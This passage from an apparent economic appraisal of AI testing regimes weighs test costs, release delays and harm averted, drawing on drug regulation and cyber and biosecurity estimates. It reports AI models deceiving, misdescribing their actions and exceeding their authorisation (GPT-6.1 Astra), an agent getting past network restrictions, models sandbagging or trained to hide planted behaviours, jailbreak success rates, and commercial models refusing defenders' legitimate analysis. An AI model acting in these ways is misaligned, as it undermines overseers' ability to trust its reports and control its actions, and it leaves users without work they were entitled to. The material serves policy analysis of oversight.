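The rule of necessity resembles the rule health economists use to discard dominated options, such as the invented clinic's policy of treating everyone. But health economists also discard some options that the legal rule would keep. Suppose test A costs £20,000 and catches 40% of dangerous models, B costs £100,000 and catches 50%, and C costs £120,000 and catches 80%. None is dominated by another, so all three are necessary in the legal sense. Yet a regulator who gave A to three-quarters of models and C to the rest would catch the same 50% as B at an average cost of £45,000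 per model. Health economists call this extended dominance and would drop B. A company might object to being assigned C at random, so in practice the regulator would give C to the models that seemed most dangerous, which should also catch more dangerous models.

The comparison is harder in AI because information has no single unit. One evaluation may be more realistic and another more statistically precise, and Mougan and colleagues concede that deciding whether such a difference matters takes judgement. They leave open how much information makes a test suitable, how to establish that two tests are equally effective, and how to weigh information against burden. Their framework also doesn't address what people do with the result, which is the deciding question in a medical appraisal.

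### Testing in tiers

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the framework with the example of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests but don't give prices.

| Test | Information | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Shows the model where to look, so failure is informative but success is only weak evidence of danger | Low |
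| BountyBench | Closer to experts' working conditions, with a wider range of tasks | Higher, because several systems must work together |
| CyberGym | Many varied flaws, with realistic discovery and more statistical certainty | Apparently the highest |

All three tests are on the frontier, so necessity alone isn't enough to choose between them. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the cheapest and moving to a more intensive test if the result is unclear or points to a higher risk. A report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) likewise recommends keeping the most rigorous and costly tests for selected models.

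The saving can be large. Suppose one of 20 new models is dangerous and a full test costs £200,000 per model. Testing all of them costs £4 million. If every model first goes through a £5,000 screen, and only the dangerous model and five harmless ones go on to the full test, the total is £1.3 million. Suppose the full test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and each false alarm leads to £30 million of needless safeguards, as in the earlier cyber example. Fully testing all 20 models would produce 1.9 false alarms on average. Screening first would reduce that to 0.5 if the two tests make mistakes independently, saving another £42 million in safeguards.

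The screen could clear a dangerous model that the full test would have caught. Each such mistake costs £370 million, which is the £400 million of damage less the £30 million that safeguards would have cost. Using the screen before the full test is then better than using the full test alone only if the screen's sensitivity is above about 85%. If the screen also flags every harmless model that the full test would wrongly flag, it prevents no false alarms and needs a sensitivity above 99%.

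A cheap first tier may not reach either figure. It treats failure as evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested, but AISI's results suggest that a model can fail because its computing budget ran out, and a model that hides its ability can fail on purpose. The regulator could reduce the first problem by giving a sample of the cleared models the full test with a large computing budget. If any of them did well, the first tier would need a larger computing budget or a stricter cut-off.

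## The cost of delayed deployment

Testing a model before release takes time as well as money, and people cannot use the model during that time. The loss from a delay is the new model's weekly benefit over what people can already use, multiplied by the number of weeks of delay, minus the harm the model would have done in those weeks.

Suppose 100 million people would each gain $1 a week from a new model compared with the one they use now. A four-week delay costs them $400 million. If half of them can switch to an equally good rival, the cost falls to $200 million. If nobody can switch, but the model would have enabled $10 million of fraud a week, the delay avoids $40 million of fraud and its net cost is $360 million. An analyst who subtracts that $40 million here would double-count it by also counting it as a benefit of testing.

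The gain per user is hard to measure. Researchers could survey users about what payment they would accept to keep using the old model for another week. Asking what they would accept to give up AI altogether would greatly overstate the gain, because a delay leaves them with the models they already have.

For a popular model, even a short delay can outweigh the benefit of testing. In the earlier cyber example, the test saved about £12 million per model before the cost of testing. If that model had 100 million users who each gained £1 a week from using it, a one-day delay would cost them about £14 million.

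The total cost also depends on whether testing one model delays work on the next. Suppose a developer plans three models, each worth another $1 a week to every user, and each needs four weeks of testing. If the developer keeps working on the next model during the tests, each model arrives four weeks late and the total cost is $1.2 billion. If the developer has to stop work during each test, the models arrive 4, 8 and 12 weeks late, and the cost doubles to $2.4 billion.

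### Time spent testing and time spent fixing

Testing delays every model, and adding safeguards further delays those that test positive. In the cyber example, 13.5% of models tested positive. If the test takes two weeks and adding safeguards takes eight, the average delay is 2 + 0.135 × 8, or about 3.1 weeks. Reducing false alarms could save at most 0.8 weeks, while running the tests alongside the developer's other pre-release work could save up to two weeks. The cyber example's £30 million for safeguards already includes the benefits lost while the developer adds them, so an appraisal that uses that figure should add only the delay from testing.

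Most of the delays AI companies announced in the summer of 2026 were to fix problems. In early August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks and, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Astra began to reach selected customers on 3 September.

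Outsiders cannot calculate from these dates how long Astra's users waited, because OpenAI has not said when it would otherwise have released the model. A two-week pause in training can delay a release by less than two weeks if staff do other necessary work in the meantime. A pause can also delay a later model instead of the next one.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI stopped further training and tool use by its most capable models after an agent got past network restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

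No testing law required these pauses, so an appraisal should include them in the comparator and not charge them to a new rule.

### What the 1962 drug law cost patients

Economists have studied the cost of delay longest in medicine. Before 1962, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to block it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress passed a law that also required companies to prove that a drug worked, gave the FDA control over their trials, and removed the 180-day limit.

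Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He estimated that they would have introduced about 41 a year if the law had not changed in 1962, based on how earlier introductions had depended on the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. A comparison with Britain provides a rough check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

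Losing these drugs would have done no harm if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors stop prescribing useless drugs as they gain experience with them, so if the drugs launched before 1962 had been useless, demand for them would have fallen soon after launch. It hardly fell. He concluded that the law had blocked good and bad drugs alike, and that on net it cost consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, breaks this down into savings of about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, a loss of $300 million to $400 million from fewer drugs and less information, and a loss of about $50 million from weaker competition.

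Peltzman's data suggest the law did slightly more good than he concluded. He used the American Medical Association's reviews to identify drugs of doubtful effectiveness or poor value. Such drugs made up 16 of the 80 reviewed drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70, a fall from 20% to about 10%. Peltzman thought the difference could be due to chance, and that the waste was in any case small compared with the value of the effective drugs. His calculation also leaves out drug safety, which he treated in separate work that Seidman calls highly speculative.

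At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had remained steady. Peltzman's projection had already allowed for the earlier decline, and he later said that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant fall. Senators also objected that sales can't show what a drug is worth, because doctors often prescribe badly. This objection is harder to answer because Peltzman measured benefits by demand.

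William Wardell, a pharmacologist, got around this problem by comparing the specific drugs available in Britain and the United States. He concluded that Britain gained from having effective drugs sooner and suffered little extra harm from side effects. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau retracted the agency's earlier statements that American patients were missing nothing.

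*The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a more recent reply to Peltzman, argues that without a regulator to judge trials, cheap and poor ones would displace careful ones. If so, a testing rule is valuable partly because it makes evidence about every product more reliable. AI developers could face the same pressure, because a company that tests carelessly can release its model sooner.

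Mulligan (2021) points out in *Peltzman Revisited* that some patients waiting for a drug turn to untested remedies that the FDA does not control. Likewise, people waiting for a new AI model may switch to a rival model with weaker safeguards. They would then lose fewer benefits because of the delay, but some of the harm it was meant to prevent could occur anyway.

Much of the loss Peltzman estimated came from drugs that companies never introduced. AI tests are less likely to stop a leading developer from building a model, because they cost a tiny fraction of what training costs. A long or unpredictable wait for approval would deter developers more than the cost of the tests.

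### Weighing wrongful approval against wrongful rejection

Regulators tend to hear more about approving a harmful drug than about failing to approve a useful one. Seidman quotes an FDA commissioner who said that Congress had held too many hearings on drug approvals to count, but that the agency could not find one on its failure to approve a drug. Patients injured by a drug can often identify the cause, while those who would have benefited from a drug that was not approved may never know it.

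Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, explore a way to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting one that works. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug, whatever the disease. An earlier version of the work, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), instead chose the trial size and approval cut-off together to minimise the expected harm to patients during and after the trial. The resulting chance of approving an ineffective drug was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.2% for prostate cancer. The figure for pancreatic cancer is high because rejecting an effective drug would harm these patients far more than approving an ineffective one.

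The same reasoning gives a cut-off for AI models. In the cyber example, a dangerous model does £400 million of damage and safeguards cost £30 million, so they are worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 7.5%. If a longer delay raised the cost of safeguards to £60 million, the cut-off would be 15%. If the damage were £4 billion and safeguards still cost £30 million, it would be 0.75%. A single cut-off for all models would therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

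A dying patient can accept the risk of a new drug for herself, but most victims of a cyberattack had no say in the release of the model the attacker used. The risks users are willing to take are therefore a poor guide to where the cut-off should be.

### Waiting for safer cars

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model in which delaying self-driving cars leads to many more deaths. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in the United States in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. By 2035 they are about 90% safer, and 40 years after they go on sale they account for 80% of miles travelled. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070.

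In a second scenario, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Drivers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. That is 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario, or about 500 for every week of the 20-year delay. The researchers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, examined 500 scenarios. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long term in all 500, and in the near term in most.

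The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale and that they improve faster when people use them more. Under the first assumption, waiting has little safety benefit to offset the lives lost. An AI regulator can't assume either, because a new model may be both more useful and more dangerous than the one it replaces.

Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, which might lead to more deaths than a cautious start would. She thought the right time to deploy was probably when the cars were somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles and said this had not influenced the work, which went through peer review.

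### When waiting pays

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* why slow adoption may be best when harm is irreversible and learning about it takes time. Suppose, for example, that the new model with 100 million users has a 10% chance of having a flaw that would cause $5 billion of irreversible damage soon after release, so the expected damage is $500 million. If four weeks of study were certain to reveal the flaw in time to fix it, waiting would be worthwhile, because it would cost $400 million and avoid $500 million in expected damage.

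If the study had only a 60% chance of revealing the flaw, waiting would avoid $300 million, which is less than waiting would cost. Waiting breaks even when that chance is 80%, which is the switching value. If half the users can move to an equally good rival, waiting costs only $200 million and the switching value falls to 40%.

Waiting is also worth less if the developer can stop the harm after release. If the developer could notice the flaw and withdraw the model after the first $500 million of damage, the expected damage would be only $50 million, and no study could justify a four-week delay. The case for waiting is stronger when users can download the model, because the developer can't recall the copies.

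To be worth its cost, a delay must also postpone the step that can't be undone. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) assume in *Robust Technology Regulation* that research is irreversible, because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. If the main danger is that a developer's methods will spread, delaying deployment while research continues may achieve little.

The main objection to waiting is that people may have to use a technology to learn what is wrong with it. If the model's flaw appears only in ordinary use, four weeks of laboratory testing will not find it. Users lose $400 million from the delay and still face expected damage of $500 million, a total of $900 million. Wardell made a similar point about drugs when he proposed relying less on a single decision before marketing and more on monitoring afterward.

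A limited release is a possible compromise. Suppose that giving the model to 5% of users for four weeks would reveal the flaw, and that damage is proportional to the number of users. The other 95% would lose $380 million by waiting, and the expected damage during the trial would be $25 million, for a total of $405 million. Immediate release has an expected damage of $500 million. But damage from a cyberattack need not be proportional to the number of users, because one capable criminal among the 5% could do great harm. The developer would therefore have to choose the first users carefully, and those users may not reveal how criminals would behave.

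### Who has to wait

A delay may affect attackers less than defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let others run it themselves. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal a restricted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival foreign model, options that small organisations and the volunteers who maintain open-source software often lack.

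In the model, each group obtains an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, there is a 39% chance that an attacker still lacks a substitute and a 50% chance that a defender does. If the restricted AI model is equally useful to both, publishing it then adds more to the defenders' expected capability than to the attackers'.

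Different rates can reverse the result. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, publication adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders after a year. Publication can also favour attackers who find substitutes faster than defenders do, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Restriction can still be the better policy when it delays defenders more than attackers. Opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money, may have no substitute for the model, so publication gives them nearly its full benefit. Commey therefore compares four policies by their total effect on welfare, including misuse, ordinary benefits and the fact that nobody can recall published weights. The table shows how often each policy was best across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

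| Policy | Main ranges of assumptions | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access through the developer | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then publication | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of cases. Within the main ranges, it was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right.

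Nobody has measured how quickly attackers and defenders obtain substitutes. Commey cites AISI's finding in July 2026 that leading models with published weights performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. This suggests that a long restriction now delays attackers and defenders less than it did, but a particular attacker or hospital may need much longer to put a published model to use.

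A developer could use the testing period to give defenders a head start. This works only if they put protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ and the early-access period lasts τ years, the probability of success is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline value of μ is 2.5 a year. With λ at 0.95, a defender has about a 70% chance of success in one year but only 17% in four weeks. A short testing period would therefore protect few defenders in time unless they could act much faster. Slow defenders (μ = 0.5) facing fast attackers (λ = 4) would have only an 11% chance of success even with an unlimited period.

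The attack on Hugging Face shows how restrictions can delay a defender. Its security team tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused requests that contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis on its own computers with GLM 5.2, a model with published weights. Commey cautions that this one case can't show how often such refusals happen, or that publishing weights would have prevented the attack.

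An appraisal should therefore estimate the effects of the delay separately for ordinary users, attackers and defenders. In the example at the start of this section, the delay avoids $40 million of fraud only if the criminals have no substitute for the new model. If they have one, and banks would have used the new model to prevent $20 million of fraud during the four weeks, the delay costs $420 million instead of $360 million.

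## Estimating the harm averted

The harm that an evaluation regime averts never happens, so nobody can count it directly. Analysts have to estimate it by multiplying the steps between a flaw in a model and damage in the world, much as a linked-evidence model joins a medical test's accuracy to patients' survival. For one new model, the calculation is:

Harm averted = p × d × a × f × H

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, d is the chance that evaluators find it, a is the chance that somebody acts on the finding, f is the share of the harm that the fix removes, and H is the harm the flaw would do if nobody fixed it. The flaw can be a dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into networks, or a bad tendency, such as acting without permission.

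Suppose evaluators find 60% of serious flaws, developers act on half of the findings, and a fix removes 80% of the harm. The regime then averts 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24% of the harm. In the earlier cyber example, 5% of models were dangerous and each of those did £400 million of damage. The expected harm was therefore £20 million per model, of which the regime would avert £4.8 million.

If developers acted on every finding, the share of harm averted would rise to 48%, compared with 40% if tests found every flaw and 30% if every fix worked perfectly. A regime with fairly good tests may therefore avert more harm by requiring developers to act on findings than by improving its tests.

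The multiplication works only if each number is conditional on the steps before it. Suppose the most harmful flaws are also the hardest to find, so that the 60% of flaws that evaluators catch would have done only 30% of the harm. The share of harm averted then falls to 12%.

### How often flaws occur and how much harm they do

Incident records are the most direct evidence of harm. Williams and Scurrell cite the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these figures severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to report problems. The counts can't be converted to a rate because nobody knows how many models or uses they came from. A simple count also gives a chatbot's minor error the same weight as a 2024 fraud in which a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues.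 These incidents all happened despite whatever tests the developers had run, so they measure the harm that remained after testing.

Risk models are meant to estimate harm before it happens. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, for attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. Because these four numbers are multiplied, the expected damage would roughly double if AI raised each of them by 20%.

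To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how much more attackers could do with a model that solved specific benchmark tasks. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. These nine assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

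With the AI available in late 2025, expected damage rose in seven scenarios and fell in two. Murray and colleagues think it fell partly because the simulated experts tended to give narrow ranges where the original data had wide ones. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also out of date, because they are based on an AI model that solved 55% of the tasks in one benchmark, and models can now solve about 93%.

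*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. In tests, Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. No model had completed the attack before 2026.

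The $67.9 billion estimate is proportional to the starting figure, so that figure's range alone would put the estimate anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Most of the other inputs are Anterola and colleagues' own assumptions. About 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing. Defenders also use AI against these crimes, but the calculation leaves this out. If defenders' AI offset half of that 73%, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

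An appraisal can't use any of these totals as H, because they compare a world with the model to a world without AI. A decision about one new model affects only the help attackers would get beyond what existing models already give them. If existing models gave them 95% of the same help, the new one would add about $3.4 billion in harm.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support a numerical estimate, so the available figures are mostly forecasts. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 people with a good record in forecasting. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory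 work. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

A later trial suggests that a model that does well on such a test may not help a beginner much. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the trial, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to succeed, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, or about four and five people. The trial used models from mid-2025, and with so few successes it could have missed a moderate benefit.

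AI had therefore passed the test sooner than the forecasters expected, but helped less in a laboratory. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. That estimate includes laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so AI misuse accounts for only part of it.

None of these sources gives a value for p. Nobody has counted how many new models have a serious flaw, partly because experts don't agree on what counts as one.

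### What evaluators find

The best evidence on detection comes from experiments in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether someone else can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. One of its guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had the most helpful extra tool.

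The 58% is close to the 60% assumed in the chain, but evaluators could do worse in practice. The investigator knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and it was counted as successful if any of its ten guesses was correct. Someone who reported all ten would also raise several false alarms about every model. The study included no models without a planted behaviour, so it doesn't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag one. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might find more.

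The average also combines very different results. Using chat alone, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The best tool worked in over 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training in concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues planted every flaw, and a flaw that arises by accident may be easier or harder to find than any of these.

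There is even less evidence on models that hide their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise with ten models and one team of auditors, which is too small to estimate a detection rate.

A short test can miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. According to Anterola and colleagues, that result is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. If the true rate were 3%, all ten attempts would probably have failed.

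### What developers do with a bad result

In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber risk after testing it. It added safeguards and set up a programme to give trusted users more access. In August, internal evaluations led OpenAI to pause some work on GPT-6 Astra and, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), to expand its safety testing.

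Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated attack, but Anterola and colleagues note that this triggered no protocol under Anthropic's safety policy, which had no threshold for cyber abilities. A company can take precautions without a formal threshold, but outsiders then have no rule for predicting what it will do.

These cases show that developers sometimes act on test results, but not how often, so they don't give a value for a. A company may announce that it delayed one model and say nothing about another that it released despite a bad result. If ten decisions to act were published, there could have been ten bad results or a hundred. To estimate the rate, analysts would need a record of every serious finding and what the developer did next. A testing rule could require developers to keep this record.

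### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case of a test result changing a decision came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking.

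Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe. It had also become less likely to slacken on difficult tasks. OpenAI therefore had to choose between a more persistent model and one that was less likely to act without authorisation. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users.

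OpenAI gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference, so the safety tests clearly affected what it did. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the company did not name. But outsiders can't estimate the harm averted without knowing how much worse the model did, or how often the same behaviour would have occurred in ordinary use.

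A hypothetical example shows how much the estimate can depend on rare, severe cases. Suppose users would have given GPT-6.1 Astra 10 million tasks a week for six weeks, and it would have exceeded its authority in 0.3% of them, compared with 0.1% for the model they already had. That is 120,000 additional cases. If each took £20 of staff time to correct, keeping the existing model averted £2.4 million of harm. If one case in 10,000 also caused £1 million of damage, it averted another £12 million. A short series of tests could easily miss damage that occurs in only one unauthorised action in 10,000.

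The comparison also has to include the model that users kept. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Shelving the new model therefore left users with one that had a related problem.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due. If GPT-6.2 fixed the flaw, scrapping GPT-6.1 may have averted only a few weeks of additional harm. If the flaw remained, scrapping GPT-6.1 only postponed some of the harm. In either case, the benefit belongs in the comparator, as does the benefit of OpenAI's other voluntary pauses.

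### How much of the harm a fix removes

Developers measure how well some of their fixes work. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a 79% reduction.

However, an attacker can try more than once. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 59%. With the earlier model it would be 99.5%, so the attacker's chance of success falls by only 41%. OpenAI also uses separate software to detect misuse, which could stop some of the remaining attempts. But OpenAI selected the requests in the test, and criminals may find more effective ones.

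A fix has to be very effective when the possible harm is large. Anterola and colleagues calculate that keeping the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year would require developers to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would allow. They call this target illustrative because it depends on their other assumptions. They have no evidence that any current system of restricted access achieves it.

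The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a large epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around safeguards and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. These measures would remove 89% of the added risk.

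Analysts should not credit an evaluation regime with all of that reduction. A developer that discovers a dangerous biological ability in its model can improve its own safeguards, but it can't make another industry screen orders. Screening would also stop some people who had never used AI, so part of the reduction is unrelated to the model.

### Harm that others would have stopped

The chain gives the total harm averted under a regime, but an appraisal needs to know how much more that is than under the comparator. Suppose the developer's own tests would have found 40% of the flaws without the regime, and 60% are found with it. If the figures for action and fixes stay the same, the developer alone averts 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16% of the harm. The regime raises this to 24%, a gain of 8 percentage points, or £1.6 million per model in the cyber example.

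If monitoring after release would also stop a quarter of the remaining harm, the share of the original harm that occurs would fall from 84% to 63% without the regime and from 76% to 57% with it. The regime would then avert 6% of the original harm, or £1.2 million, which is a quarter of the £4.8 million from the first calculation.

Monitoring can work quickly. Mint reports that when an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions in September 2026, the company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. They could do so because the incident happened inside OpenAI's own systems. Many businesses that use AI are less prepared. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which only 9% of small firms actively monitored the AI they had in operation.

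Users also stop some harm, for example when a programmer reads an agent's code before installing it. They are more likely to check a short piece of work than one that took an agent all night, so their share of the protection may shrink as models take on longer tasks.

### When a clean result does harm

A test that misses a flaw can leave people worse off than no test, because they may drop other precautions. A bank that learns that a model has passed an official cyber evaluation might put off repairing its systems. False reassurance of this kind is a negative benefit, and analysts should subtract it:

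Share of harm averted = d × a × f − (1 − d) × g

Here g is the proportion by which harm rises when people trust a wrong result. In the original example, if g is 20%, the regime averts 24% of the harm and adds 0.4 × 20% = 8%, leaving a net reduction of 16%. The switching value of g is 60%, above which the regime would add more harm than it averts.

The danger of false reassurance is greater when the regime is compared with a developer's own tests. Suppose people take little notice of those tests and relax only after an official result. The regime adds 8 percentage points of protection beyond the developer's tests, so false reassurance (g) of 8 points would cancel its benefit. Evaluators can reduce g by stating plainly which abilities they tested and how many attempts they made, though a headline may include only the word "passed".

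The differing findings on GPT-6 Astra show how this could happen. A user who read only OpenAI's statement about authorised scope might have given the model more freedom than a user who had also read AISI's results. Nobody appears to have measured how much users relax after a reassuring result.

### Putting deaths and money in one unit

Governments often convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, the total amount a group of people would pay to remove small risks that add up to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $13.7 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation set for 2024. An attack on hospitals that cost $200 million and led to ten deaths would count as $337 million of harm.

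The *Green Book*, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, far above the £25,000 to £35,000 that NICE now uses in technology appraisals. That figure represents what people would pay for better health, not what a health service could achieve with the money. The Treasury's figure is more suitable if developers pay for AI tests, because their spending doesn't come out of the health budget.

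AI laws and studies also pair numbers of deaths or casualties with sums of money, though they do not claim that the two are equal. Illinois, California and New York all use 50 casualties and $1 billion in their definitions of catastrophic risk, a ratio of $20 million per casualty. Parry and colleagues asked about outbreaks that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion of damage, a ratio of $10 million per death. The official American value of a statistical life lies between these two figures.

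If analysts convert harms into money using each country's own value for preventing a death, a death in a poor country counts for less, because richer people can pay more to avoid a risk. A single global value avoids this but does not match what people in each country would pay. Some harms, such as the exposure of private medical records or a loss of trust in elections, have no comparable official price.

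A value based on small risks to individuals is also a poor guide to the harm from many deaths at once. At $13.7 million each, 100,000 deaths amount to $1.37 trillion, but that leaves out closed schools, overwhelmed hospitals and the political effects of an epidemic. Anterola and colleagues express biological harm in casualties to avoid a disputed conversion to money. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) similarly proposes a score that resembles expected casualties per incident. An appraisal can report deaths alongside the monetary total, with a converted figure for readers who want one.

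### The dispute over catastrophic harm

Forecasts of a very large disaster differ so much that an average can mislead. When Parry and colleagues first asked about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, a quarter of the forecasters put it at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more. If the outbreak killed 100,000 people, the expected loss would be about $69 million at the lower figure and $13.7 billion at the higher one. A regime that removed 1% of this risk would be worth $0.7 million or $137 million a year, respectively.

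The economist Martin Weitzman saw a more serious problem than a wide range of estimates. His argument, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), depends on how fast the probability of a disaster falls as its size increases. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of $1 billion of damage, which adds $10 million to the expected loss. If each tenfold increase in damage is a hundred times less likely, the next two steps add $1 million and $100,000, and the total levels off at about $11 million. If each step is only ten times less likely, every step adds another $10 million. If each is five times less likely, every step adds twice as much as the one before, and the expected loss depends almost entirely on the largest disaster the analyst includes.

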